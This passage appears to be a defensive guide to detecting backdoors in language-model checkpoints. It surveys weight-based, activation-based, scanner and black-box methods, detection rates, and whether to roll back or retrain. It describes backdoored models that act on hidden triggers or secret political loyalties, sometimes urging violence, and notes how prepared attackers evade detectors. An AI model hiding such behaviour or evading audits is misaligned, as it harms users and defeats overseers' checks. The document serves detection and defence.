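Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, measured in the trusted model. A token that the fine-tune treated specially should have a high score.

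On their own these scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same model tends to act strongly on the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore scores at least five clean fine-tunes as well, and calculates how unusual the suspect's score is for each token:

z(k) = (s(k) − average clean score)/(standard deviation of clean scores)

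In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 of the ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, that Khilar counted.

The same score can also show whether a model has a backdoor. The first version flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained with a different learning rate. A version corrected for the overall size of the weight changes flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. But six clean models is a very small sample, and even a true false-alarm rate of 39% would produce no false alarms 5% of the time.

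Khilar's main experiments all used one artificial task and models with at most about 500 million weights. Detection may be harder in larger models. Khilar cites another type of weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

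### Using a public model as a stand-in

A team may have the suspect's weights but no trusted version of the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a public model instead, which can even come from a different family. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the stand-in learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the activations still differ:

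score(x) = Σ ‖h(stand-in, x) − h(suspect, x)‖

The sum runs over the layers, and h is the activation at the last token of prompt x.

A test prompt can help reveal a backdoor without containing the exact trigger. One of the test models recited a Voldemort quotation when a user wrote about Harry Potter like an obsessive fan. A tester who didn't know about this backdoor might still notice that the highest scores all came from prompts about Hogwarts, and investigate further.

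The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the activations differed. They scored the ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor all came first. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78 on their better measure, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A sleeper agent with a fixed trigger string scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

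These scores show how well the method guides a search when a backdoor exists. They do not provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because some prompts will rank highest even for a clean model. The result also depends on having test prompts near the trigger. The researchers had a language model write most of the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they specified a few groups of related prompts themselves. They say any large collection would contain such groups.

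### Recovering the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files and looks for three signs of a backdoor. The first is that a trigger dominates the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. When the trigger is present, the rest of the prompt has little effect on the output, and the next token often becomes far more predictable.

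The second sign is that backdoored models tend to repeat the examples used to train the backdoor. When Microsoft's researchers prompted such models with the markers that normally structure a chat, the models wrote out fragments of this data, sometimes including the trigger. The third is that a damaged or incomplete trigger often works too, so the scanner does not need to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects text that the model seems to have memorised, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how much they behave like triggers. The team can then test the top candidates. Microsoft tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and reports a low false-positive rate without giving a figure. Khilar says that what appears to be the same scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents and raised no false alarms. If a team could expect that performance, a clean result would lower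 the 5.2% in the example to about 0.7%.

The scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code in varying ways. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoor, which responded to a kind of prompt instead of a fixed phrase, and found only weak signs of memorised data.

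The scanner may also be less useful against someone who edits a checkpoint directly, because the model may never have trained on examples of the backdoor. Tanveer tried a simple probe based on Microsoft's idea. A model trained on poisoned data produced the attacker's chosen phrase in 31 of 39 samples, though never the trigger. A model with directly edited weights produced neither.

Studies disagree about how exact a trigger has to be. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off a backdoor, which makes it easier to find. But near matches to the trigger had little effect on most of Liu and colleagues' edited models. Their editor had deliberately tried to keep near matches from working, and a tester should expect a careful intruder to do the same.

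### A scanner that clears nobody

Tanveer built a scanner that can also work without a trusted copy of the model. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and looks for replies that request an action, such as running a program or downloading a file. In one altered model, it found a token that produced a request to open Notepad. The scanner does not carry out these requests.

Its possible verdicts are "backdoored", "suspicious" and "clean". In a test on 22 models, it rated four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It rated the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

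A tester should read "suspicious" as meaning that the scanner found no clear evidence of a backdoor. In this test, 17 of the 18 models that received the label were clean. A "backdoored" verdict is much more useful because it comes with a token and a reply that the team can check.

Tanveer adjusted the scanner's rules after seeing how they worked on some of these models, so the scanner will probably do worse on new ones. The sample is also tiny, so detecting four of five backdoors is compatible with a true detection rate from about 28% to over 99%.

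### Reading the weights alone

Tanveer's and Microsoft's scanners both have to run the suspect model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained a language model to judge another network from its weights alone, without a trusted copy or test prompts. Their system converts each row of weights into something like a token, which the language model reads together with a question about a possible oddity, such as whether some neurons are inactive.

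The researchers trained the detector on about 4,400 small networks that had harmless defects but no backdoors, and tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. On one type of backdoor, it had an AUROC of 0.93 and caught 94% of the backdoored networks while flagging 20% of the clean ones. Across four types, its AUROC was 0.81, and it did worst on a backdoor that took a different route through the network.

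With the rates for the first type, a clean result would lower the probability of tampering from 5.2% to 0.4%. An alarm would raise it only to about 21%, because clean models are so much more common in the example that most alarms would be false.

These networks had about 2,000 weights each, and the researchers say that feeding in the weights this way takes too much computation beyond a few million. A language model has billions, so a team cannot yet use the method on a real checkpoint.

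### Black-box audits

A team that cannot open the model's files can still question the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well questioning works on versions of Qwen-2.5 that they had fine-tuned to secretly support one politician. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user towards violence, sabotage or terrorism. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

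The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations designed to trigger it, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the trigger conditions. On ordinary conversations, the average KL divergence from the original models was below 0.006 nats, far less than 4-bit compression typically causes, so a tester had little to notice there.

The researchers tried five simple techniques and collected 30 replies for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. For example, they asked the model directly about its loyalties, or started its answer and let it continue. They also gave the auditor different hints.

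| What the auditor knew | Replies that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that sets off the behaviour, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 0–17%, depending on the technique and model |

The 17% came from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly, and is five replies out of 30. When the researchers mixed the poisoned examples with much more ordinary training data, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than about 3% of replies, even when the auditor knew which politician it was. The simple techniques raised no false alarms on the original models once a person had checked the results.

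Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a program that holds longer conversations with a model and scores its behaviour. Petri could not reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals unless the auditor knew both the politician and the situation. Even then, the results had to be compared with those from the original models. The altered models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of the audits, but the original 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Small models sometimes go along with an extreme prompt without any secret training.

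An auditor can check a specific suspicion by swapping in other names. When the researchers did this with the five simple techniques, the 7-billion-weight model showed the loyal behaviour in 18% of replies for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. But the auditor has to guess the right name first. Testing 100 people in 50 situations, with 20 conversations each, would take 100,000 conversations.

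The failure may be partly due to how narrowly these models had learned the behaviour, since they showed it less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests. An attacker with better training data might produce a loyalty that appears in more situations, which would make it more useful to the attacker but perhaps easier to find.

### Attackers who prepare

Most of these detection rates come from tests against attackers who did nothing to avoid the detector. Some detectors fail when the attacker prepares for them. Khilar found two ways to defeat the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, and at least one left the backdoor fully effective. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some preparations hid a backdoor from output and activation comparisons, while others hid it from weight comparisons. No method they tested resisted both kinds of preparation.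 Haselhorst and colleagues report that the prepared attack they tried on their own detector weakened the backdoor before hiding it, but someone else may find a better attack.

The team should therefore combine checks that examine different things. If two independent checks each catch 90% of backdoors and flag 10% of clean models, clean results from both lower the 5.2% to 0.07%. If both miss the same backdoors, the second clean result adds very little. Two programs that look for large changes in the same weights are probably not independent.

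An intruder can't easily prepare for a detection method that did not exist at the time of the tampering, which is a good reason to store the suspect checkpoint safely even after the team has stopped using it.

### Choosing whether to keep the checkpoint

The team can keep using the checkpoint, return to an earlier one or retrain. It rarely has proof of whether the checkpoint was tampered with, so it has to weigh what it would lose by replacing the model against the harm a backdoor could do.

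Suppose a working backdoor would cost the company $10 million. With a 5.2% chance of a targeted change, keeping the model has an expected cost of about $520,000. The team should return to an earlier checkpoint if doing so costs $100,000 and would remove the danger. If another check has lowered the probability to 0.4%, the expected cost is about $40,000, and keeping the model is cheaper. These estimates are rough, but they show that the same test results can justify different decisions. The decision also depends on how the model is used, since a model that suggests recipes can do less harm than one that writes code for a bank.

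A team that keeps the checkpoint can limit any damage by giving the model fewer permissions and having people approve its riskier actions. It can also monitor the model's activations during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests in which simple activation detectors predicted when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. The detectors worked without knowledge of the trigger, but they might fail on another kind of model or against an attacker who had prepared for them.

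Repairing the checkpoint may not remove a backdoor. In one of Khilar's experiments, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight the detector had examined was reset to its original value. The detector had found traces of the trigger, but the backdoor did not depend on those weights alone. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived further safety training. If the team has a complete trusted copy, it should use that instead.

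### Finding the last good checkpoint

To return to an unaltered checkpoint, the team needs to know when the alteration happened. If a test reveals the change, the team can run the same test on older checkpoints, starting halfway between the last one it trusts and the suspect. If that checkpoint shows the change, the team next tests the middle of the earlier half; otherwise, it tests the middle of the later half. It keeps halving the range this way until it finds the first altered checkpoint, which takes six tests if there are 63 checkpoints between the trusted one and the suspect.

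This search works only if every checkpoint after the alteration shows the change. An intruder may have edited one saved file while training continued from the weights in the processors' memory, in which case the later checkpoints are unaffected. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may appear gradually and have no clear starting date. An early checkpoint may also contain the change but be unable to show it, for instance if the backdoor makes the model write code and the model has not yet learned to program.

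Missed detections are more dangerous than false alarms here. Suppose the test reveals the change in an altered checkpoint 80% of the time, and three of the six checkpoints tested are altered. If the results are independent, the chance of catching all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. A miss makes the alteration seem more recent than it is, so the team might return to a checkpoint that already contains it. After a false alarm, the team goes back further than necessary, which requires extra training but is safer. The team should repeat the test on the checkpoint it plans to use and perhaps go back a little further.

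If the tests can't detect the change, every checkpoint passes, including the suspect one, and the search can't find where the change was introduced. A pass from a checkpoint saved in March is then no more reassuring than a pass from one saved in June.

If the team could recover the trigger, it could solve this problem by trying the trigger on each older checkpoint. Without the trigger, access records may still show when the intruder could first have reached the files, and a digest taken before then can confirm that an older checkpoint is unchanged. The team should choose a checkpoint from before the first possible access, even if later ones have passed every test.

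If the team can repeat the training run exactly, it can rerun the training between saved checkpoints and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. The first mismatch shows when the weights were altered, even if the model's behaviour seems normal. Rerunning every interval takes as much compute as the original training over those intervals, but it produces a replacement for the suspect checkpoint.

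### When to retrain

Retraining from scratch makes sense when no saved checkpoint is old enough to trust, or when the training itself may have caused the problem. It is the most expensive option, and it achieves nothing if the intruder still has access or the new run reuses poisoned data or sabotaged software. The team has to check for these problems first.

Checking the data can be easier than checking the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.1%, it was one of three, still enough to give a human reader reason to investigate. But a sample of 100 would usually miss poison that makes up only a few examples in a million, and Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can write training data that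 looks harmless.
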